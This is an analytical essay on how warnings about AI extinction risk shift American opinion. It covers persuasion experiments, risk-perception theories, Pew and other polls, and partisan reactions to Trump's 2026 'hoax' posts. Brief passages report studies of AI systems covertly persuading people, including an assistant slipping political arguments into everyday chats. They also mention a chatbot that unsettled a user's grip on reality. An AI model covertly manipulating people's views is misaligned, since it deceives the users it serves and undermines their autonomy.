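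The 15 people who had heard a little about the subject changed their estimates most, raising them by 12 points on average, and none lowered them. Those with moderate knowledge raised theirs by 10 points, and those who had heard a great deal by 3. Of the ten who called themselves experts, eight did not change their estimates and two lowered them.

An argument understandably moves people most when they first hear it, but the groups had arrived with similar estimates, so the newcomers left more frightened than people who knew the subject better. The experts may have missed the force of the argument, or they may have known replies to it, such as Kestin's point that language models learn from human writing and so may be better placed to understand human values. Maciej Cegłowski's advice about clever arguments for strange conclusions applies to this audience, though ten experts are too few to settle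 who was right.

The audience was also self-selected, meaning that people had chosen to attend. Before Soares spoke, 93 per cent of the 89 agreed with the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The starting figure of 50 per cent therefore does not measure public opinion. Self-selection may affect the change too, because people who choose to hear a speaker are probably more open than most to being convinced, and anyone who was bored or annoyed had less reason to fill in the second survey.

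The study also had no control group. Little can have happened in the outside world during that hour, so something about the evening changed people's answers, but it may not have been the arguments. People were sitting among others who were nodding, had just been asked the same question, and could guess which answer the speaker hoped for. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the social pressure and used anonymous polling to reduce it. It would have been better to assign seats by lottery and also survey the people who missed out that same evening.

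### Does a longer warning do more?

The Existential Risk Observatory ran a similar study in April 2023, using a single article or video instead of an event. It showed each of 350 Americans one of seven real items and asked how concerned they were before and after. Fox News' video raised concern by 0.7 points out of 10, and items from CNN and the Economist raised it by 1.5. Yudkowsky's article in Time, which called for AI development to be shut down, raised the average estimate of the chance of extinction by 11 percentage points, more than any other item.

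These studies used different scales, so the table shows each change as a share of the scale's full range.

| Study | What people read or heard | Compared with | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Five headlines | People who read none | 3–7% |
| Existential Risk Observatory | One article or video | Their own earlier answers | 7–15% |
| Hou and colleagues | Seven or eight pages | Their own earlier answers | 10% |
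| Harvard event | About an hour | Their own earlier answers | 6% |

An hour-long talk by a practised speaker changed people's views no more than reading a few headlines or pages did, partly because most of the Harvard audience had heard the case before. The studies also asked different questions, and it is easier to say that you feel more concerned than to raise your estimate of the chance that the world will end. The two largest changes come from studies that compared people's answers only with their own earlier answers, which encourages people to change their answers to show that they were paying attention.

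Asking people to judge how their own views have changed is even worse. In a small pilot by Wilson, people read about catastrophic risks for an average of three minutes, and 79 per cent then said they had become more concerned. The expected answer is fairly obvious from the question, though most of them may well have been telling the truth.

### Fear, hope and a victim

The tone of a warning can matter as well as its length. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* reports an experiment that Johanna ran for a master's degree at Oxford. The 1,200 American participants read a frightening article about existential risk, a hopeful one about efforts to reduce it, a mixture of the two, or nothing. The frightening article raised people's sense of the risk the most. Nine per cent of its readers called the risk extremely high, compared with 2 per cent of those who had read nothing. Readers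 also found it less credible than the other articles, which weakened its effect.

Support for policies depended on tone in a different way. All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, apparently because they were more confident that regulation would work, though the differences between the three articles could be due to chance. Support for a six-month pause in AI development rose most among readers of the frightening article. Johanna admits testing too many things without firm predictions. Each tone also had only one article, so some other feature of the articles could explain the differences.

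In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, Tabi Ward and colleagues gave 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia a short story about one of several AI risks, including deepfakes, biased facial recognition and harmful chatbots. Half of the stories followed one victim and half gave statistics. Every story raised concern, but the ones about a victim raised it more.

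This is awkward for people who warn of extinction, which has no victims yet and would have too many to picture. But the most compelling story in Ward's experiment was also the only invented one, about someone harmed by a nerve agent that AI had designed. Readers can apparently find a danger vivid even if it has not happened, though a single imagined victim is no evidence of how likely the danger is.

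### Persuading and mobilising

All these studies measured persuasion, or changing what people think. Campaigners also need mobilisation, or getting people to do something, such as sign a petition. Either can happen without the other. Someone may come to believe that AI could kill everybody but do nothing because he can't imagine what would help, or he may phone his senator about jobs without having changed any of his opinions.

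*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, published in November 2025, looks for the messages most likely to build public pressure on governments to guard against an AI catastrophe. Its authors, Philip Trippenbach, Isabella Scala, Jai Bhambra and Rowan Emslie, want governments to do this. They come from the Seismic Foundation, which tries to engage the public on AI risk; Blue State, a campaign agency; and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank.

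The authors tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, and people picked the ones that would make them most and least likely to act. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did very well, and those about existential risk came last. The authors had a stake in finding messages that work, but little reason to want this result, since they say early warnings of mortal danger had moved them and their colleagues to action. They concede that most of the public is different.

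The method ranks the 18 messages without showing whether any of them would get people to sign a petition. One theme would come first and another last whether all the messages worked or none did. Each theme also has only three messages, so the wording of one can lower the whole theme's score. A line about a chatbot that was a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real lowered the score of the mental health theme, which would otherwise have been about average.

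The test did not require anyone to act, so the ranking does not show a serious problem for a campaign built on jobs. People in the focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but rarely thought of them as a reason for political action, because they felt it was up to them to retrain.

The paper also tracks Google searches for "AI regulation", which stayed near zero through the 2023 extinction statement and the Bletchley Park summit, then rose in August 2025, when the press was reporting the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. People at least make these searches unprompted, but the data end a year before Jacob Coxon's resignation.

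In its focus groups, Engagious found a script that combined both kinds of message and worked with conservative and liberal men and women. It began with jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children, then described the attack on Hugging Face, and mentioned catastrophe only at the end. People who agreed with the beginning may have been more willing to hear the rest. But Engagious did not test the same script in a different order, so the order may have had nothing to do with the script's success.

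Hoes and Gilardi came closest to measuring action. They asked some participants to support a petition for responsible AI development and recorded whether they signed, but the main text of their article reports only the ratings. Johanna asked people whether they meant to read more about the risks or bring them up in conversation within six months. The frightening and hopeful articles both strengthened those intentions a little, but nobody checked whether the conversations took place.

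### Weeks later

None of these studies reports following up with its participants later. The Harvard audience answered the second survey before going home, and Hou's readers answered theirs right after reading. The best guide to whether any effects last is research on persuasion about other subjects.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people discussed an issue in writing with either an AI system or a skilled human persuader. When the researchers contacted them again in September 2026, about 14 per cent of the AI system's effect remained, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the charity part of the study, neither the AI system nor professional fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating some four and a half months later. If the Harvard audience's average rise of 6 points faded as much as the AI system's effect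 did, less than one point would remain.

People often see more than one warning about AI, though the effects of repeated exposure may not add up. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports that a single open conversation with a chatbot about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, shifted people's views by 0.36 standard deviations, a large effect for this kind of research, but that eight weeks with an assistant that slipped similar arguments into everyday conversations had little effect.

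Some effects do last. In another experiment by the same researchers, on a different issue, people's views three weeks later were still 0.10 standard deviations from where they would otherwise have been. The warnings about AI were also harder to ignore than an argument about basic income that a chatbot works into a chat about something else, because they were the main news story for much of September 2026.

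## How does opinion change, and do people follow their political leaders?

Experiments on warnings usually last a few minutes, and participants don't hear anyone call the warning a hoax. Outside the laboratory, people form their views of AI over years, while hearing conflicting claims from journalists, neighbours and politicians. Social scientists studying nuclear power, war and climate change have developed several theories of how opinion about a danger changes in these conditions, and each implies something different about AI.

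### Dread and news

Paul Slovic, an American psychologist, studied why people fear some things that kill few people and tolerate others that kill many. In a 1987 article in *Science*, he described a study in which several groups ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power first, while a small group of experts ranked it twentieth and motor vehicles first. The experts' rankings closely followed annual deaths. Laypeople's judgments also depended on dread (whether a danger seems catastrophic, fatal and beyond their control) and unfamiliarity (whether it is new, invisible and poorly understood).

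An AI system that escapes control and kills everybody scores about as high as possible on both, so Slovic's theory predicts that many people will fear it before it has hurt anyone, whatever their politics. This fear isn't necessarily irrational, since nobody can count the yearly deaths from a disaster that would happen only once.

The theory also suggests that people will relax as AI becomes familiar, but the evidence is mixed. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in February and March 2026, 34 per cent of heavy AI users expected it to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 46 per cent of non-users. But people who dislike AI have a reason to avoid it, so the dislike may have come first. Use and dislike have also both grown over time. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) put weekly use at 56 per cent in October,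 seven points higher than in December 2025. Boudreau's *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (2026), for the same organisation, reported that opinions of AI had become much less favourable between December and September. Getting used to chatbots may do little to make superintelligence feel familiar.

In 1988 Roger Kasperson, Slovic and several colleagues proposed that journalists, officials and campaigners can strengthen or weaken the public's response to a hazard. They called this the social amplification of risk. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 killed nobody, but it badly damaged the industry, partly because people took it as a sign that the engineers did not understand their own reactor. The attack on Hugging Face was similar in that it did limited harm, but people learned something from it about what AI agents might do.

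On this theory, worry about AI should rise and fall with coverage, and a president who calls the danger a hoax may be able to reduce that worry. But a theory in which institutions can either increase or reduce a fear will fit almost any poll. It can be tested only if it specifies who will listen to whom.

### Party and group

John Zaller, an American political scientist, argued in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that people do not have fully formed opinions on most issues. When a pollster calls, they answer from whatever considerations come to mind, many of which they got from politicians and the news. People who follow politics hear more messages, but they are also better at recognising and rejecting those from the other side. An elite cue is a signal from a politician or other prominent figure that people use instead of studying an issue themselves.

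In a made-up example, Trump posts that AI risk is a hoax. A Republican who follows politics closely has an 80 per cent chance of hearing about the post and, if he does, a 50 per cent chance of accepting the claim, so the chance that it persuades him is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. A Republican who ignores politics has a 70 per cent chance of accepting the claim if she hears it, but only a 10 per cent chance of hearing it, so the chance that it persuades her is 7 per cent. A Democrat who follows politics closely also has an 80 per cent chance of hearing about the post, but perhaps only a 5 per cent chance of then accepting the claim, so the chance that it persuades him is 4 per cent.

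Zaller's model predicts that if party leaders disagree about AI, their supporters will too, starting with those who follow the news. If the leaders agree, attentive people in both parties should change their views in the same direction. He found both patterns in opinion about the Vietnam War. In 1964 attentive liberals and conservatives both tended to support the war, but by 1970, after prominent liberals had turned against it, attentive liberals had too.

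Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope tested Trump's influence in an experiment published in 2019. They chose policies on which he had at some time taken both sides, and told some people that he held the liberal position and others that he held the conservative one. Republicans moved towards whichever position they were told was his. Those who knew little about politics followed him most. This fits Zaller's model, because in an experiment even people who pay little attention to politics hear the message.

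Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, puts less weight on politicians. His theory of cultural cognition holds that people judge a risk by what their group values. One person's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, but he can lose friends over it. People who dislike restrictions on business tend to doubt dangers that would justify them, while people who distrust big business tend to believe in those dangers. Knowledge does not remove this divide, and in a 2012 study by Kahan and his colleagues, the Americans who did best on a test of science and mathematics were the most divided about climate change.

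Kahan's theory predicts that groups will disagree little about AI until the subject acquires a political meaning, and will then split in a way that more information won't resolve. He and his colleagues later ran an experiment on the Zika virus, which had not divided Americans. People who read articles connecting the virus to climate change or illegal immigration split along cultural lines about how dangerous it was, while those who read an ordinary public-health article did not.

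Trump has since made connections of this kind. *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 19 September 2026 he again compared the campaign against AI to the Russia investigation and blamed both on the "Radical Left Dumocrats". If Kahan is right, Republicans who read that have a new reason not to worry about AI, because worrying would make them sound like Democrats.

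### Most of the change came in one year

In 2021, roughly two Americans were more concerned than excited about AI for every one who was more excited than concerned. By 2026, the ratio was more than five to one. Roser gives these ratios from Pew Research Center's surveys. The yearly figures, reprinted in The Living Library's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, show that opinion did not sour steadily.

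| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Concerned people per excited person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 2.1 |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 2.5 |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 5.2 |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 4.6 |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 5.0 |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 5.8 |

Nearly all the change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In those months ChatGPT became popular, and both the open letter calling for a pause and the one-sentence statement on extinction appeared, so the figures cannot separate people's reaction to the product from their reaction to the warnings. Since then the concerned share has stayed within two points, even though AI became far more capable and the warnings more frequent, which suggests that fear does not simply follow the volume of news.

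The ratio also makes small changes look large. It rose from 5.0 to 5.8 in the last year because the concerned share rose two points and the excited share fell one, changes that could easily be due to chance. Roser notes that Pew worded the question differently in 2021, asking about "artificial intelligence computer programs" after a short definition. The 2022 answers were almost the same as in 2021, so the wording probably made little difference.

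Overall opinion can stay steady while the views of particular groups change. In June 2026, Pew Research Center found for the first time that a majority of adults under 30 (55 per cent) were more concerned than excited about AI.

### The parties change places

The largest shift not visible in the overall figures was between the parties. In Pew's 2021 and 2023 surveys, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned about AI, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). That gap had closed by June 2025. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, based on a survey of 5,023 adults, reported that 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were mainly concerned. A year later, the figures were 49 per cent for Republicans and 56 per cent for Democrats.

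The national figure was 52 per cent in both 2023 and 2026. If the parties are about equal in size, Republican concern must have fallen by around ten points over those three years while Democratic concern rose by around eleven.

The obvious explanation is that Trump returned to office in January 2025 and championed the industry, so Republicans followed him and Democrats moved the other way. The Washington Times (2026) links the similar split over AI companies' reputations to his administration.

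But people may also worry more about a technology when they distrust the government that is supposed to oversee it. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reported in 2026 that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans that the US government could regulate AI effectively. The most likely reason is the change of president. If so, Trump affected opinion by holding office, whether or not people knew what he thought about AI.

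Kahan's theory has some difficulty explaining why Republicans were the more worried party in 2023 and Democrats in 2026. Democrats' greater suspicion of big business would explain their worry in 2026, but people's values do not reverse in three years. Kahan could answer that values stayed the same while AI's political meaning changed, for example when the heads of several technology companies attended Trump's inauguration. That is plausible, but it would be more convincing if someone had predicted it beforehand.

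Although Trump favours AI, the share of Republicans who trusted businesses to use it responsibly fell from 41 to 35 per cent in a year (Gallup, 2026). This was the biggest drop in any political group, though Republicans remained the most trusting.

In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern about extinction rose from 42 to 61 per cent among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, but stayed about the same among conservatives (45 and 44 per cent). This need not conflict with Pew's result, because conservatives and Republicans are overlapping but not identical groups, and a person can become more cheerful about AI in daily life without changing her mind about the risk of extinction.

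American opinion about climate change divided in much the same way. In 1997 Gallup found Democrats and Republicans only a few points apart on whether global warming had begun to have effects. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats thought it had, while the share of Republicans who agreed had barely changed, at about two in five.

The gap between liberals and conservatives on extinction grew because liberals changed their views, so its growth is not evidence that conservatives listened to Trump. Trump and his allies may have kept conservatives from becoming more worried too, but a poll cannot show this without some way of knowing what conservatives would have thought otherwise.

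Trump's "hoax" posts cannot have caused the party gap that Pew reported in September 2026, in which Democrats were more worried than Republicans. Pew interviewed people between 22 and 28 June, eleven weeks before the first posts. Readers could easily have thought the posts caused the gap because Pew published the party comparison on 16 September, two days after the posts began. If Trump caused any of the gap, he did it with his earlier support for AI.

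### Attention jumped, and opinion mostly stayed put

September 2026 comes close to a natural test of how opinion responds to a burst of warnings. Johnston reported a jump in AI's salience after Jacob Coxon's resignation, citing the polling firm Blue Rose Research. He was passing on a post on X, so the size of the jump is uncertain. Boudreau also found that the share of Americans who named AI as a policy priority had more than doubled since December, but only to 16 per cent.

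Opinion about whether AI is good or bad barely moved. In March, 55 per cent of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In September, 53 per cent said so, and the pollster called the figures "little changed".

These results are compatible. A nurse, for example, might have decided in 2023 that AI would do more harm than good, and then thought about it perhaps twice a year. If her colleagues talk about Coxon every lunchtime in September 2026, she may start thinking about AI daily but still give Quinnipiac the same answer she would have given in March. Her increased attention matters to politicians because she may now choose a candidate partly on what he says about AI.

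Quinnipiac's question was also a poor measure of whether people believed the warnings, since someone could come to believe that AI might kill everyone in 2035 and still find it useful for planning meals. Changes in opposite directions also cancel out. If five people in every hundred came to see AI as harmful that month and seven others stopped seeing it that way, the harm figure would fall by two points although twelve people had changed their minds.

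Other polls suggest that opinion did move on narrower questions. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026) reported on a survey of Americans that The Economist and YouGov ran from 18 to 21 September. Pew then surveyed 5,273 adults from 12 to 18 October, and *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reported that more people worried AI was moving too fast.

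The Pew survey also found sharp rises, especially among young adults, in the share of people who expected AI to harm the environment and schools. Neither Coxon nor Amodei had been warning about schools. Social amplification may still explain some of these rises, since data centres had become an issue in elections around the country, but if so, local campaigners and teachers probably did more of the amplifying than the heads of AI companies.

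### Did Republicans follow Trump?

If cues from a president work quickly, Republicans should have become less worried soon after 14 September. *Trump and AI* (2026) polled 1,007 likely voters online on 15 and 16 September. Asked for their top priority in AI, 73 per cent of Republicans chose safety and 18 per cent chose innovation. Among Democrats, the figures were 80 and 10 per cent.

The same poll suggests why the posts had not had more effect. Seventy-seven per cent of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president, but only 40 per cent approved of his AI policy. Most of the rest, 42 per cent of all Republicans, were unsure rather than opposed. Twenty-eight per cent of Republicans thought Trump himself put safety ahead of innovation, so they could choose safety and think they were agreeing with him.

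The next polls found much wider differences between the parties. In the Economist/YouGov survey, 53 per cent of Democrats, 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Labow reports that in an AP-NORC poll a few days later, 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans said AI was developing too fast.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
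|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 17 February–20 March | AI will have a negative impact on the country | 45% | 38% | 7 |
| Pew, from Roser | 22–28 June | More concerned than excited | 56% | 49% | 7 |
| *Trump and AI* | 15–16 September | Safety is the priority | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| YouGov | 18–21 September | The risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| AP and NORC, from Labow | 24–28 September | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 |

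Each poll asked a different question, so we can't conclude from the last column that Trump's posts tripled the gap in a week. "Very serious" counts only people with strong feelings, and the parties may have differed in strength of feeling all along. Trump's quarrel with the companies was about the pace of AI, so a cue from him should show most on that subject, and the 22-point gap is consistent with one. To know whether he widened the gap, we would need the same question put to both parties in August.

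The AP and NORC poll also found that the parties hardly differed on some subjects, including the importance of keeping AI under human control and protecting workers. Even on the pace of AI, more than half of Republicans held the view that Trump had spent two weeks attacking. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in Albuquerque, disagreed with them. She told Ortutay and Sanders that AI would keep progressing and that "the speed doesn't really bother me", but she could have formed that view without reading anything Trump wrote.

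Only Navigator Research seems to have published results by party for the same question asked shortly before or during the first posts and again some weeks later. It asks people whether they have a favourable or unfavourable view of AI.

| Republicans' view of AI | December 2025 | September 2026 | 1–5 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 55% | 47% | 54% |
| Unfavourable | 38% | 48% | 39% |

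Boudreau published Navigator's first September results on the 17th, so if these figures come from that survey, at most three days of interviews took place after the posts. By early October, Republicans had become seven points more favourable. That change is consistent with the warnings having unsettled them and Trump having then reassured them.

It could also have happened by chance. Republicans are only part of each poll's sample, so their figures vary more than those for the whole sample. AP-NORC (2026) interviewed 669 Republicans in September, with a margin of error of plus or minus 4.7 points. The margin for the change between two such polls is about 6.6 points (4.7 times the square root of two). A seven-point rise would barely exceed that, and would fall within the margin if Navigator interviewed fewer Republicans.

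People who were not Republicans also became more favourable towards AI in Navigator's October poll. The favourable share of all respondents rose from 42 to 46 per cent. If four in ten respondents were Republicans, the share among everyone else rose by about two points, so roughly five points of the Republicans' seven-point rise need a separate explanation.

Trump's posts are one possible explanation. Another is the safety accord that AI companies signed at a White House summit on 29 September, just before the interviews began. The accord may have calmed people who had been worried, but 59 per cent of Americans had heard little or nothing about the summit and the accompanying executive order, so it cannot have reassured most people directly. It is also possible that September was the unusual month, since the October figures almost exactly match those from December.

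Republican voters were also hearing conflicting messages from Republican politicians. Senator Josh Hawley had backed a bill on AI risks. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, said that data-centre companies had dug their own grave. A New York Times and Siena College survey of 1,503 likely voters, which Stan cites, found that 47 per cent of Republicans opposed building data centres to power AI, compared with 75 per cent of Democrats. ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026) reported the division during the campaign. Under Zaller's model, contradictory cues should have a weak effect, which is roughly what the polls show.

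The public has not yet decided which party to trust on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead in the New York Times survey. Two weeks later AP and NORC found the parties nearly level, with 23 per cent trusting the Democrats more, 21 per cent the Republicans and 39 per cent neither. Only about half of each party's supporters told AP and NORC that their own party would handle AI better. In October Navigator found a nine-point Democratic lead, but 44 per cent of respondents chose neither party or "don't know", compared with 20 per cent on immigration.

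Party leaders therefore have a good deal of room to shape opinion on AI. On immigration, most voters already know what their side thinks, so another speech changes little. On AI, many Republicans were unsure whether they even approved of Trump's policy, and a clear, repeated message from him might move them more than a few posts in September did. The heads of AI companies have less personal influence because fewer people know who they are. In October, Navigator found that 83 per cent of Americans were unfamiliar with Amodei and 65 per cent with Sam Altman. Verasight's April figure for Amodei was much lower, perhaps because its question was less strict.

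### How to find out who follows whom

Each new poll usually questions different people, so it can show that Republicans as a group have changed but not that any particular Republican has. The share of Republicans who hold a view can change even when nobody's opinion does. Suppose 50 of 100 Republicans are worried about AI. Trump calls the worry a Democratic hoax, and ten of the worried ones are annoyed enough to stop calling themselves Republicans. Now 40 of the remaining 90 are worried, or 44 per cent. Polls would show Republican worry falling by six points, which could be mistaken for Republicans adopting Trump's view.

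Panel data solve this problem, because researchers question the same people more than once and can sort them by the party they named at the start. The political scientist Gabriel Lenz used such data in *Follow the Leader?* (2012) to study several issues that became prominent during election campaigns. He found that voters mostly changed their opinion to match the politician they already supported, rather than switching to one who agreed with them. In 2000, for example, George W. Bush and Al Gore disagreed about letting people invest some of their Social Security contributions in shares, and many voters adopted the position of the candidate they already preferred.

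A useful panel on AI would have questioned Republicans in August 2026, put the same questions to them in October, and asked whether they had heard about Trump's posts. Suppose concern fell from 50 to 42 per cent among those who had heard about them, and from 50 to 48 per cent among those who had not. The two-point fall would be a rough estimate of how much concern would have dropped without the posts, and the other six points would be the estimated effect of the posts. This estimate would be uncertain, because people who hear about a president's posts follow the news more closely and would also have seen more of the warnings about AI.

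An experiment could deal with that by showing half of a sample of Republicans one of the "hoax" posts and the other half an unrelated post by Trump, then asking everyone how worried they were. Another group could read the same claim with no name on it. This would show whether Trump can change Republicans' minds when they are made to read his posts, while the panel would show whether he changed them in practice.

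Some of the necessary panel data may already exist. Pew's June and October surveys both drew on its American Trends Panel, a group of people it surveys repeatedly, so some of them probably answered both. If Pew asked the same questions each time, it could compare individual Republicans' answers to see whose had changed.
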